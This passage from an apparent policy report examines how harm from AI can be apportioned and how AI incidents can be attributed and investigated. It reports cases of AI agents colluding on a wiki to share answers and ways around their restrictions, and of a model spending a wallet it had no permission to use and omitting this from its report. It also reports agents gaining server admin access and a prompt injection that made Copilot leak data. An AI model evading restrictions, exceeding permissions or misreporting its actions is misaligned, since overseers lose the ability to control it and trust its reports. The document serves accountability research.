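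The figures depend on how InfluenceMap draws up its list of producers. *The Carbon Majors Database 2023 Update* covers 180 producers but attributes only 69 per cent of emissions to them. Much of the change probably comes from splitting up coal emissions from China and five other countries, which the database had previously treated as national totals. The figures also depend on the period covered. Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions* attributes 31 per cent of emissions since the Industrial Revolution to state-owned companies and 24 per cent to investor-owned companies. For 2024 alone, Climate Attribution's *Carbon Majors* (2026) puts the state-owned share at over half.

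An oil company can object that motorists burn the petrol and could drive less. Supporters of the database reply that producers profit from the fuel, and that holding a few companies to account is easier than holding billions of drivers to account. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* shows how few there are. Measuring the carbon more accurately wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the same tonne can correctly appear in both the oil company's account and the motorist's, as long as nobody adds the two together.

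The same dispute arises when a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails. A producer rule assigns the harm to the developer and a user rule assigns it to the criminal, but another company may have built the chatbot on the developer's model. The experts in the Delphi study of 24 risks gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for addressing the risks, but their judgments don't measure who causes the harm.

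The producer rule also fits AI less well than it fits fuel. A litre of petrol releases about the same carbon whoever burns it, while the harm from a model depends heavily on what the user does with it. However, a developer can often refuse dangerous requests or close an account, whereas an oil company has little control over what drivers do with its petrol.

### Causes that act together

Some harms need several causes at once. Suppose AI model A writes convincing messages that trick hospital staff into revealing passwords, and hacking tool B exploits the access those passwords give. Model A alone adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, tool B alone adds 1, and the two together add 9.

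One way to measure each source's contribution is to ask how much the total threat would fall without it. If A alone poses a threat of 2 points, B alone poses 1, and together they pose 9, then removing A lowers the total by 8 points and removing B lowers it by 7. These contributions add up to 15 points, more than the total. Counting only what each source poses alone gives 3 points and leaves 6 unassigned.

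In 1951 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a rule that avoids both problems. The analyst adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| B, then A | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The rule follows from four assumptions:

- The shares add up to the total.
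- Two causes that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- A cause that never adds anything gets nothing.
- A cause's share of two separate dangers, such as fraud and hacking, is the sum of its shares of each.

Only the Shapley value meets all four assumptions, but a reasonable person might give one up. The Shapley value divides the 6 extra points equally between A and B. Dividing them in proportion to what each adds alone, 2 to 1, would give A 6 points in total and B 3. This breaks the last assumption, but it isn't obviously less fair.

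The shares also change with the list of causes. Suppose a rival releases model C, which does exactly what A does, so that having both is no more dangerous than having one. Or suppose the analyst counts the criminals as a cause, since there would be no attacks without them:

| Causes on the list | Model A | Tool B | Added cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 4 | – |
| A, B and rival model C | 2 | 5 | 2 |
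| A, B and the criminals | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

When C appears, A's share falls from 5 points to 2, although A is just as capable as before. Removing A would now achieve nothing, because criminals would switch to C. In the last row, the criminals get less than 40 per cent of the total although every attack requires them.

The Shapley value can't determine blame, because it uses only the size of the danger under each combination of causes. Blame also depends on what people knew, what they intended, what the law required and how easily they could have prevented the harm. B's makers might have built it to help hospitals test their own security, while A's developer might have ignored warnings from its staff.

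The Shapley value is also a poor guide to what a regulator should restrict. With only A and B on the list, A's share is 5 points, but removing A reduces the danger by 8. The regulator needs to know the size of that reduction, the cost of the restriction and how likely users are to switch to something else.

The calculation also requires an estimate for every combination of causes. Two causes have four combinations, counting the one with neither, and ten causes have 1,024. For AI, most of these estimates would be guesses, because nobody has seen what happens when only some of the models and tools exist.

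### Incident counts without usage figures

Analysts who compare AI companies usually have to start from counts of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases into a list of 9,001 incidents since 2016 to see whether companies had warned investors about the relevant risks. Suitable filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were available for 1,901 incidents. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76 per cent of these.

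The 76 per cent does not measure the five companies' share of the harm from AI. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involve no company registered with the SEC, and the figure leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The count also gives a fatal crash the same weight as a misleading image in search results.

When several companies deployed the AI system involved in an incident, Allmendinger and colleagues divide the incident equally among them. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but it doesn't show that the companies contributed equally. The choice of whom to list also varies. For an incident in which hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, while Allmendinger and colleagues link incidents only to organizations that provided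 or deployed the system.

Even a complete count would not show whose systems are more dangerous to use. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a count mixes three things, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = incidents per unit of use × amount of use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose developer X has 40 recorded incidents and developer Y has 10. X's models are in use for 400 million hours a year and Y's for 20 million. X discloses its failures, so the databases contain 80 per cent of its incidents, but only 20 per cent of Y's:

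| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Hours of use | 400 million | 20 million |
| Recorded incidents per million hours | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of incidents recorded | 80% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 50 |
| Actual incidents per million hours | 0.125 | 2.5 |

X has four times as many incidents as Y in the raw count, but Y has 20 times as many per hour of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that database counts are probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That may be true for both X and Y, but comparing their counts is reliable only if the databases miss the same share of each company's incidents.

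Driverless cars are a rare case with better data. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report any collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly figures were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also covers other places, but delays in press coverage didn't explain it.

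The mileage reports are also needed to measure how the incident rate changed over time. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the cars became safer.

For general-purpose AI, it isn't clear what should replace miles. An hour of conversation about recipes creates less opportunity for harm than an hour in which an agent can run code and send emails. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage and finds that usage is rising substantially faster, which suggests that incidents per use are falling across the industry. But the usage index consists mostly of consumer figures, while the proposal is mainly about businesses and agents.

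Its incident index also adds together harms, lawsuits, and misuse that companies detected and stopped. A developer that looks harder for misuse and publishes what it finds would therefore raise the index, even if it prevented harm. In their SEC filings, companies reported only 1.7 per cent of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues checked, so a developer that began to disclose all its failures could quickly look like the most dangerous one. Equal reporting duties for all developers, with outside checks, would reduce this bias against developers that disclose more.

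### Open models, shared suppliers and competition

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, change and run it. The developer has no record of most uses, and other people may have removed the model's safeguards or trained it further. If someone uses an altered copy to make a fake intimate image, the original developer, the person who altered the model, the website that hosts the copy and the user have all contributed to the harm.

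Abraham and colleagues met this problem when they studied 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025. They had no figures for how often people used the software, which others had copied thousands of times, so they counted the "stars" (bookmarks) that users gave eight popular tools on the software site GitHub. A star shows that someone was interested in a tool, but not how often they used it, if at all. The researchers could estimate when the problem grew, but couldn't divide it among the tools' makers. They also found that their measure of risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. Acting on the platforms that spread the images may therefore work better than acting on the makers of the tools, although one policy change is limited evidence.

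Shared suppliers can cause the opposite problem by making one source look like many. Suppose five companies build customer service agents on the same model, and a flaw in that model causes two incidents at each company. Counting by deployer attributes two incidents to each company, while counting by supplier attributes all ten to the model's supplier. Allmendinger and colleagues don't link incidents to the supplier of an underlying model in their main analysis. They report that including suppliers doesn't change their results, but those results concern disclosures to investors. Including suppliers could still change a ranking of companies by incidents.

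Some of the danger comes from how companies affect one another. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Tiers* that competitive pressure to cut corners will be especially severe for the most capable systems. Suppose two developers would each create 1 point of risk if they worked alone. When they compete, both shorten their tests and each creates 3 points, for a total of 6. An incident count would correctly attribute half the total to each developer, but would not show that competition causes 4 of the 6 points. A minimum testing period for both companies could remove those 4 points without closing either company.

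A company with no incidents can contribute in this way. If a third developer announces an early release date and the other two hurry to beat it, the extra accidents will involve their models and not its own. To assign the third developer a share of the threat, an investigator would need evidence about why the others hurried, such as minutes of the meetings where they changed their plans.

### What an apportionment for AI would need

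*Risk Tiers* grew out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened in 2025 with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. In the memo, Caputo and colleagues point out that most discussion of risk management concerns the procedures of individual companies, while society bears the risk from all of them together. They say it is hard to determine the overall level of risk, which parts of it come from which systems, and how different systems might interact. They recommend more standardized risk management and say that frameworks for "analyzing organizational risk contributions" would help governments understand the overall risk, but they don't supply such a framework.

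A limit on each company's risk doesn't limit the total unless someone also tracks how many companies there are and how their systems interact. If ten companies each keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe from their own models below 1 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year could still be almost 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming the risks are independent.

None of the monitoring bodies described so far appears to publish a breakdown of the total risk from AI by developer, model or type of user. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates AI's share of all catastrophic risk but doesn't divide that share among companies.

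A monitoring body could start by adapting the Hald equation to one kind of harm at a time. To study fraud, it would separate types such as fake investments and false invoices, which would take the place of strains, and treat each AI model as a food. It would then need:

- the share of a random sample of sessions on each model in which someone attempts each type of fraud, judged by the same criteria at every developer (p)
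- the total use of each model, in the same units (M)
- police or bank figures for each type of fraud, including an estimate of how much would happen without AI

It could use these to try to estimate how often each type of fraud succeeds (q) and how much each model helps (a). For incidents with a known origin, it would also want to know the model version, the supplier of any underlying model, and the company that deployed the system.

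Developers hold most of the first two kinds of data and have commercial reasons to keep them private. The samples would also contain people's conversations, so the body would need strict rules on access. It might have to let auditors work inside the companies and take away only totals. The data would still be incomplete for open-weight models, because people can run them on their own computers. The body could ask hosting companies for usage figures, but it should leave the rest of the harm unassigned, as Rigby and colleagues did with the regions they couldn't observe.

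The equation might still fail to separate the models. Criminals can use most chatbots for the same types of fraud, so the mix of attempts on one may look much like the mix on another. The same problem arises when different foods all carry the same strains. Better evidence might come from sudden changes, for example if one developer blocked a type of fraud and police reports of it fell soon afterwards. But if criminals moved to another model, the reports might not fall, even if the first model had been their main tool.

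## Identifying the system and the operator behind an incident

Any count of incidents by model or company depends on tracing each incident correctly. Journalists and officials often say only that a company's AI did something, which leaves unclear which system acted, who ran it, and who directed or permitted the act.

Suppose a shop operates a customer service agent built on a large developer's model, and the agent deletes a supplier's files. If an employee told the agent to delete them, retraining the model would achieve little. If the agent went beyond its instructions, the developer's model may be faulty, and the shop may have given the agent too much access.

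### What the evidence can show

Different people hold the evidence, and each kind can mislead:

| Evidence | What it helps to identify | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network records, such as the addresses that sent requests | Operator | Affected site, cloud company, developer | Many customers share a cloud company's addresses, and intruders often work through other people's computers |
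| Account and payment data | Operator | Developer, cloud company | People steal accounts or open them under false names |
| Logs of instructions, outputs and actions | System, operator and who gave the order | Operator, and the developer if it hosts the model | The operator may have deleted them, or the agent may have altered them |
| Writing style and habits | System | Anyone who can read the output | Models trained on each other's text write alike, and a user can ask for a different style |
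| Model identifiers, such as a name or version number | System, sometimes operator | Whoever received the message | Anyone can type a name, and models sometimes get their own wrong |
| Permission settings and staff messages | Who permitted the act | Operator | A broad permission may not show whether anyone had this act in mind |

Some culprits plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left traces in their software that pointed to North Korea. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

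An agent's own explanation is weak evidence too. AI Investigations, an online guide for investigating AI incidents, advises readers to treat a model's answers as "artifacts, not testimony". It also describes a February 2026 case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer after code it had submitted was rejected. As of June, nobody had reliably identified who deployed the agent, and people disagreed about whether it had acted on its own.

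### The German wiki

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web for signs of unauthorized agents. According to The Next Web, they had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. They found that thousands of agents had been posting on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in ten years.

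*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, presents the researchers' evidence. The agents' task was apparently to look up facts online in several timed rounds. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and a break of about 43 minutes, but only 65 seconds for a later question. Many agents got questions that others had already answered, so knowing the questions in advance was very useful. The agents were supposed to read web pages without writing to them, but they found a way to post on the wiki, where they shared questions, answers and ways around their restrictions.

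The first posts appeared on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up some of them on 2 June, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, but activity rose sharply on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

Several clues pointed to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses heavily. OpenAI's tool for fetching web pages usually opened the edited page within minutes of the edit. From 21 June, the day before the agents stopped, people also visited the wiki from addresses registered to OpenAI.

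These clues are good evidence that the agents used OpenAI's models, but weaker evidence that OpenAI ran them. An outside customer using those models on rented Azure computers could have left very similar traces. Even the visits and the sudden stop fit this explanation, because OpenAI's staff would probably also have investigated a customer's runaway agents and cut them off.

The researchers gave three reasons to doubt that an OpenAI customer was running the agents. The agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, which would have been unusual and expensive for an outsider. Nobody could find the tasks among public tests. Some of the agents' conduct would probably also have triggered the safeguards that OpenAI applies to customers. OpenAI was therefore the most likely operator, though this evidence did not rule out a customer.

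On 5 September, the day after Reuters published the story, OpenAI confirmed that "our agents wrote to several internet sites", in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. The company said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it considered it similar to others it had already shared. The statement didn't name the model or the other sites. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* notes that OpenAI confirmed only that the agents were its own and did not comment on details such as their impersonation of the wiki's administrator.

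What the company knew about the incident is also only partly clear. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) says officials had learned of it weeks before the story. If the visitors in June were employees, some staff knew of it about two and a half months before the public did. This early knowledge doesn't show that anyone permitted the posts. To find out whether anyone did, an investigator would need the agents' instructions and the messages of the staff who ran the test or training.

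On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six other cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Nine days later it said it had notified dozens of organizations about its models' activity during training and evaluations. One example it gave of what it calls "agent spam" was the use of public wikis as message boards, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The same day, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done.

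Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave the published wiki data to his AI agent and had it search other sites for the same odd names and phrases. By 10 September he and other volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). But they couldn't link most of these sites to any company, and much of the work had no independent confirmation.

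The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records and reported on 5 October that it had found unapproved edits and millions of automated requests. It said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the foundation said it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents. OpenAI replied that it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026).

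Wikimedia's investigation focused on OpenAI, and the volunteers searched for names and phrases they already knew. Both methods are sensible, but they will find more activity from a known source than from an unknown one. The findings therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents cause most such trouble on the web.

Incident databases can add errors. The OECD monitor has two entries for the wiki case, both with AI-written summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. An investigator who relied on either date would search the wrong year's logs and suspect the wrong models.

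### Misuse that only the developer can see

Anyone could check the wiki researchers' work because the site's edit history was public. But when a person misuses a hosted model, most of the evidence is in the developer's private records. Scientific American reported, for example, that after the July attack on Hugging Face, the company could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model it used.

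In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said a group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Anthropic said it had closed the accounts and told the affected organizations. It also said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

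Anthropic was well placed to know that its own model had acted, since it had the logs. It also had the account data, although this might not reveal the users' real identities. Its claim about the Chinese government needed much more evidence, such as links to earlier attacks or information from intelligence agencies, but the report didn't explain what evidence Anthropic had.

Several security researchers objected that Anthropic's report contained none of the technical details that companies normally share after an attack, such as the network addresses the intruders used. Without these details, other defenders couldn't look for the same group in their own systems or test Anthropic's conclusion. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an error that outsiders had no way to find. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the AI had made thousands of requests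 in all, often several per second.

Anthropic may have withheld details for good reasons, such as the victims' privacy, but it also had a commercial interest in the story, which presented its model as powerful and recommended AI for cyber defence. That interest doesn't make the story false. A monitoring body could have examined the logs in confidence and then published separate judgements about the model, the account holders and the alleged sponsor.

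OpenAI publishes similar reports. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* says that the company looks for patterns across a user's activity instead of judging isolated exchanges. In one case it identified a criminal network believed to be in Cambodia. Wolens, a writer for PC Gamer, reports that when OpenAI accused a Chinese operation of using ChatGPT to stir up opposition to data centres, the Chinese embassy in Washington said it hadn't read the report but opposed "groundless attacks". American politicians who support data centres had already begun to cite foreign interference as a cause of the opposition, although OpenAI had found that the campaign had little effect. A public accusation can therefore affect politics before anyone outside the company has checked it.

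### Combining the evidence

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine several clues. Suppose they start with odds of 1 to 4 that company X ran some agents, a probability of 20 per cent. They then assign each clue a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if X ran the agents than if somebody else did.

Say the network records match X's usual cloud service. The investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance of such a match if X is responsible and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't, so the ratio is 10. A security firm then also names X. They put the chance of this at 60 per cent if X is responsible and 20 per cent otherwise, a ratio of 3. If the two clues are independent, the investigators multiply:

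1/4 × 10 × 3 = 7.5

Odds of 7.5 to 1 are a probability of 7.5/8.5, or about 88 per cent.

But suppose the security firm based its conclusion entirely on the same network records. Anyone who already has the records then learns nothing from the firm's conclusion, so its ratio is 1 instead of 3:

1/4 × 10 × 1 = 2.5

The probability is now 2.5/3.5, or about 71 per cent. Ten more firms that read the same records wouldn't raise it further. A monitoring body should therefore find out what each source relied on before counting it as separate confirmation.

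The result also depends on the starting odds and on who else could be responsible. If the starting odds were 1 to 20, the two independent clues would give a probability of only 60 per cent. In the wiki case, Azure addresses and OpenAI-like names are strong evidence against an unrelated company that uses its own models. They do much less to distinguish OpenAI from one of its customers, so a single ratio for "OpenAI or somebody else" would hide the main uncertainty.

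A denial by X would hardly change the odds, because companies tend to deny such accusations whether or not they are true. OpenAI's admission was much stronger evidence, since a company has little reason to accept blame for embarrassing conduct by agents it didn't run.

### Chemical weapons inspectors and the naming of culprits

An 88 per cent probability might justify demanding a company's logs but would be a weak basis for a penalty. An attribution body therefore needs a published standard of proof. It also needs permission to name the culprit, which chemical weapons inspectors got only after a long dispute.

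The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. In 2014 it sent a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate reported attacks in Syria. The mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but its mandate didn't cover who had used it. In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a separate body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible.

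The mechanism attributed several chlorine attacks to the Syrian government and two mustard gas attacks to the Islamic State group. In October 2017 it also held the government responsible for the sarin attack that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia, Syria's ally, objected that investigators had not visited the town and had relied on evidence from opposition-held areas. The mechanism's leaders replied that a visit would have been too dangerous and that they had enough evidence without it. Russia vetoed three attempts to renew the mechanism's mandate in October and November 2017, and the mechanism closed.

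Other countries then moved the task to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators in Syria, and it set up the Investigation and Identification Team. The team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" they were responsible. UN commissions of inquiry often use the same standard, which is lower than the proof "beyond reasonable doubt" that criminal courts require.

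In its first report, in April 2020, the team concluded that the Syrian Air Force had carried out three chemical attacks near the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It judged that such attacks would have required orders from senior commanders, but it couldn't establish the exact chain of command. An AI investigation could similarly trace an agent to a company but fail to find out which manager had approved its access.

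Russia and Syria argued that the treaty didn't allow the OPCW to assign blame and that the vote gave it a power belonging to the Security Council. They also complained that the team relied on samples and witnesses provided by others, some of whom it didn't name. These are real weaknesses, though the Assad government made them worse by refusing to let the team into the country. To compensate, the team compared evidence from several kinds of sources, but readers still have to trust its judgement of material they can't see.

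The history supports keeping attribution separate from fact-finding. A government may be more willing to let inspectors test for a chemical if they aren't also there to assign blame, much as pilots report their mistakes to NASA instead of the agency that could punish them. The end of the joint mechanism also shows the danger of a short mandate whose renewal a culprit's ally can block.

### Proposals for a cyber attribution body

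In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for an independent organization to investigate cyberattacks by governments and publish the evidence. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The same year, RAND's study *Stateless Attribution*, which Microsoft funded, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. The consortium's members would be technical experts from companies and universities, and governments would have no formal role, so that no state could control the findings.

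Nobody set up either body. Governments with strong intelligence services can already trace many attacks themselves, often from secret sources they won't show to outsiders. They also want to decide when to accuse another country, because an accusation can damage trade talks or increase pressure to retaliate. Governments that carry out attacks have even less reason to support an investigator. A body that excludes states is under less political control, but it lacks their intelligence and any power to obtain evidence. Private security firms have much of the remaining evidence, but they compete with each other and owe confidentiality to their clients.

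Governments have made joint accusations over cyberattacks. In February 2018 the United Kingdom, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malware that had spread from Ukraine and caused billions of dollars in damage. Agreement among allies is some evidence that an accusation is correct, but if they share the same intelligence, it may be closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

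AI incidents that involve a hosted model would be easier to trace because the developer usually has records of the session, and only a handful of companies host the most capable models. An investigator with access to those companies could often identify the system and the account. Identifying a foreign sponsor would still be as hard as in any other cyberattack. Most uses of open-weight models would also leave no such records.

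### Identifiers and records for AI agents

Wikimedia complained about the effort it took to investigate and attribute the agents' activity. It asked AI companies to make their agents easy for site owners to identify, as Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had already recommended identifiers for agents, along with activity logs and live monitoring.

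One possible identifier is a digital signature. The operator attaches a label to each request and signs it with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. Anyone without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so a signature is much better evidence than a name that anyone can type. The label could contain the model version, a code for the operator and a session number. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites.

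A signature doesn't show who permitted an act, and it works only when the request carries one. An agent that finds an unintended way onto the internet, as the agents on the German wiki did, might send requests without a signature. Operators could reduce this problem by adding the signature at a network gateway that the agent can't change. Even so, a missing signature wouldn't prove that a request came from a person.

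Retained records can fill some of these gaps. On 26 June 2026 an OpenAI research model working on a programming task spent test currency, which has no real-world value, from a wallet it had no permission to use. Its final report left this out. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that, in its reasoning log, the model considered whether it had permission and judged the spending acceptable. The log helped OpenAI conclude that the model had substituted its own judgement for the owner's permission. A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions, so investigators should compare it with the original instructions and the access settings.

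OpenAI discovered this incident on 25 September, 91 days after it happened. If the company had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost the evidence the day before it discovered the incident.

Keeping everything is expensive. In autumn 2026, OpenAI said it had 50 petabytes of records to review, at more than $500,000 a day (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day*, 2026). It didn't find out until 29 September that its agents had accessed an Australian state government's website in June. A searchable index of each agent's outside connections would probably help more than storing more text. There is also no standard way to preserve an agent's state after an incident, according to AI Investigations, and shutting the agent down can destroy evidence.

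The harm to privacy may be harder to reduce. Agent records can contain medical questions, business secrets and other people's personal data, and the records can leak. Fortune (2026) described a public university log in which agents' activity had exposed a user's access key. A permanent identifier would also let websites track a person's agent across sites and build a profile of its owner.

Removing personal details protects users but can make attribution impossible. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites. It couldn't notify those users individually because anonymization kept it from matching the images to accounts, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*.

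As a compromise, the operator could give websites a random code that changes with each session. It would keep the list that connects codes to accounts, and would disclose an entry only for a specific incident and under a court order or similar authority. Most of the underlying conversations could have a fixed deletion date, except for records that an investigator has asked the operator to preserve. The operator would still control the evidence when its own agents were under suspicion. It could therefore send a monitoring body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, which would reveal any later alteration without disclosing their contents.

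## Investigating why an incident happened

Once investigators know which system acted and who ran it, they still have to find out why it acted that way. A company that knows only that its agent deleted a customer's files can switch the agent off, but it can't tell whether its next agent will do the same. Air crash investigators have decades of practice at finding causes, and much of their method also applies to AI incidents.

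### From records to recommendations

An investigation starts by preserving records, because they disappear quickly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Boeing couldn't find any paperwork for removing the panel at its factory, and its security cameras had long since recorded over the video of the work.

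Investigators then reconstruct the sequence of events. Interviews and a photograph showed that workers had removed the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and that someone had put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

The missing bolts were the immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, also asked how a factory could deliver a plane without them. It concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and it criticized the FAA's supervision of Boeing. If investigators had stopped at the bolts, they would have blamed a few mechanics, and other mechanics could have made the same mistake.

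Sometimes even the immediate cause is unclear, and investigators have to test rival explanations. In 1991 a United Airlines 737 crashed at Colorado Springs, and the NTSB couldn't determine why. In 1994 a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in a similar way, killing 132 people. Boeing suspected that a pilot had pressed the wrong rudder pedal, while others suspected a fault in the valve that controls the rudder. In 1996 the crew of a third 737 had trouble with the rudder but landed safely and could describe what had happened. Tests then showed that the valve could jam and move the rudder the opposite way from the pedal. In 1999 the NTSB named this as the most likely cause of the Pittsburgh crash, and it later reached the same conclusion about the 1991 crash.

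The last steps are to recommend changes and check whether anyone makes them. In this case, the FAA ordered airlines to install a redesigned rudder control system.

Investigators of AI incidents have the advantage that they can rerun the same model under changed conditions. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files after it read a web page with hidden instructions. The page may have caused the deletion, or the agent may sometimes delete files when it runs short of disk space. Investigators could run the task 200 times with the page and 200 times without it. If the agent deletes the files 60 times with the page and 4 times without it, the page accounts for most of the deletions, but the agent also has a smaller fault that doesn't depend on the page.

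A few reruns would not be enough, since a model can behave differently each time. An agent that misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of behaving well in 50 runs in a row (0.98⁵⁰). Investigators would need about 150 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

### A framework for incidents involving agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted these methods to AI agents. They sort possible causes into three groups:

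| Factors | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects a model to its tools | An OpenAI update in April 2025 made its GPT-4o model flatter users; the company suspected that several changes had combined to cause this |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | A customer service agent gives generic advice because it can't open the customer's order history |
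| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans a duplicate |

"Cognitive" here describes faults that investigators can see in an agent's output. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that agents think as people do.

In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public information showed that Copilot's filters had failed to block the email, but not whether the model had failed to recognize the instructions as hostile or had recognized them and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the logs, the model's written reasoning, and documents about Microsoft's defences and the fix, according to Ezell and colleagues.

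They recommend that developers keep:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it, with times and version numbers
- a history of changes to the model, its training and its software
- a record of what each tool did and what state it was in before, during and after the agent used it
- the settings that investigators need to run the model again

An incident report could contain redacted records, and the developer would give investigators the full versions on request. But the developer may have deleted the records by then. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep data for a default period, extend it after an incident, and set longer periods for risky uses such as financial decisions. A short default would still fail when a company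 discovers an incident late, as OpenAI did in the wallet case.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use, covers poor supervision and organizational influences as well as crew errors. Ezell and colleagues' framework includes a developer's design choices among its system factors but has no separate category for managers who ignore a warning or approve a risky test. Its three groups of factors also describe one agent at a time, so an investigator has to treat messages from other agents as part of the context.

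### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed outside account of the July 2026 attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorized messages since May. By late June, they were using an internal server that supplied them with software, and on 26 June one of them gained administrator access to it. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the server. It approved a restart on 7 July.

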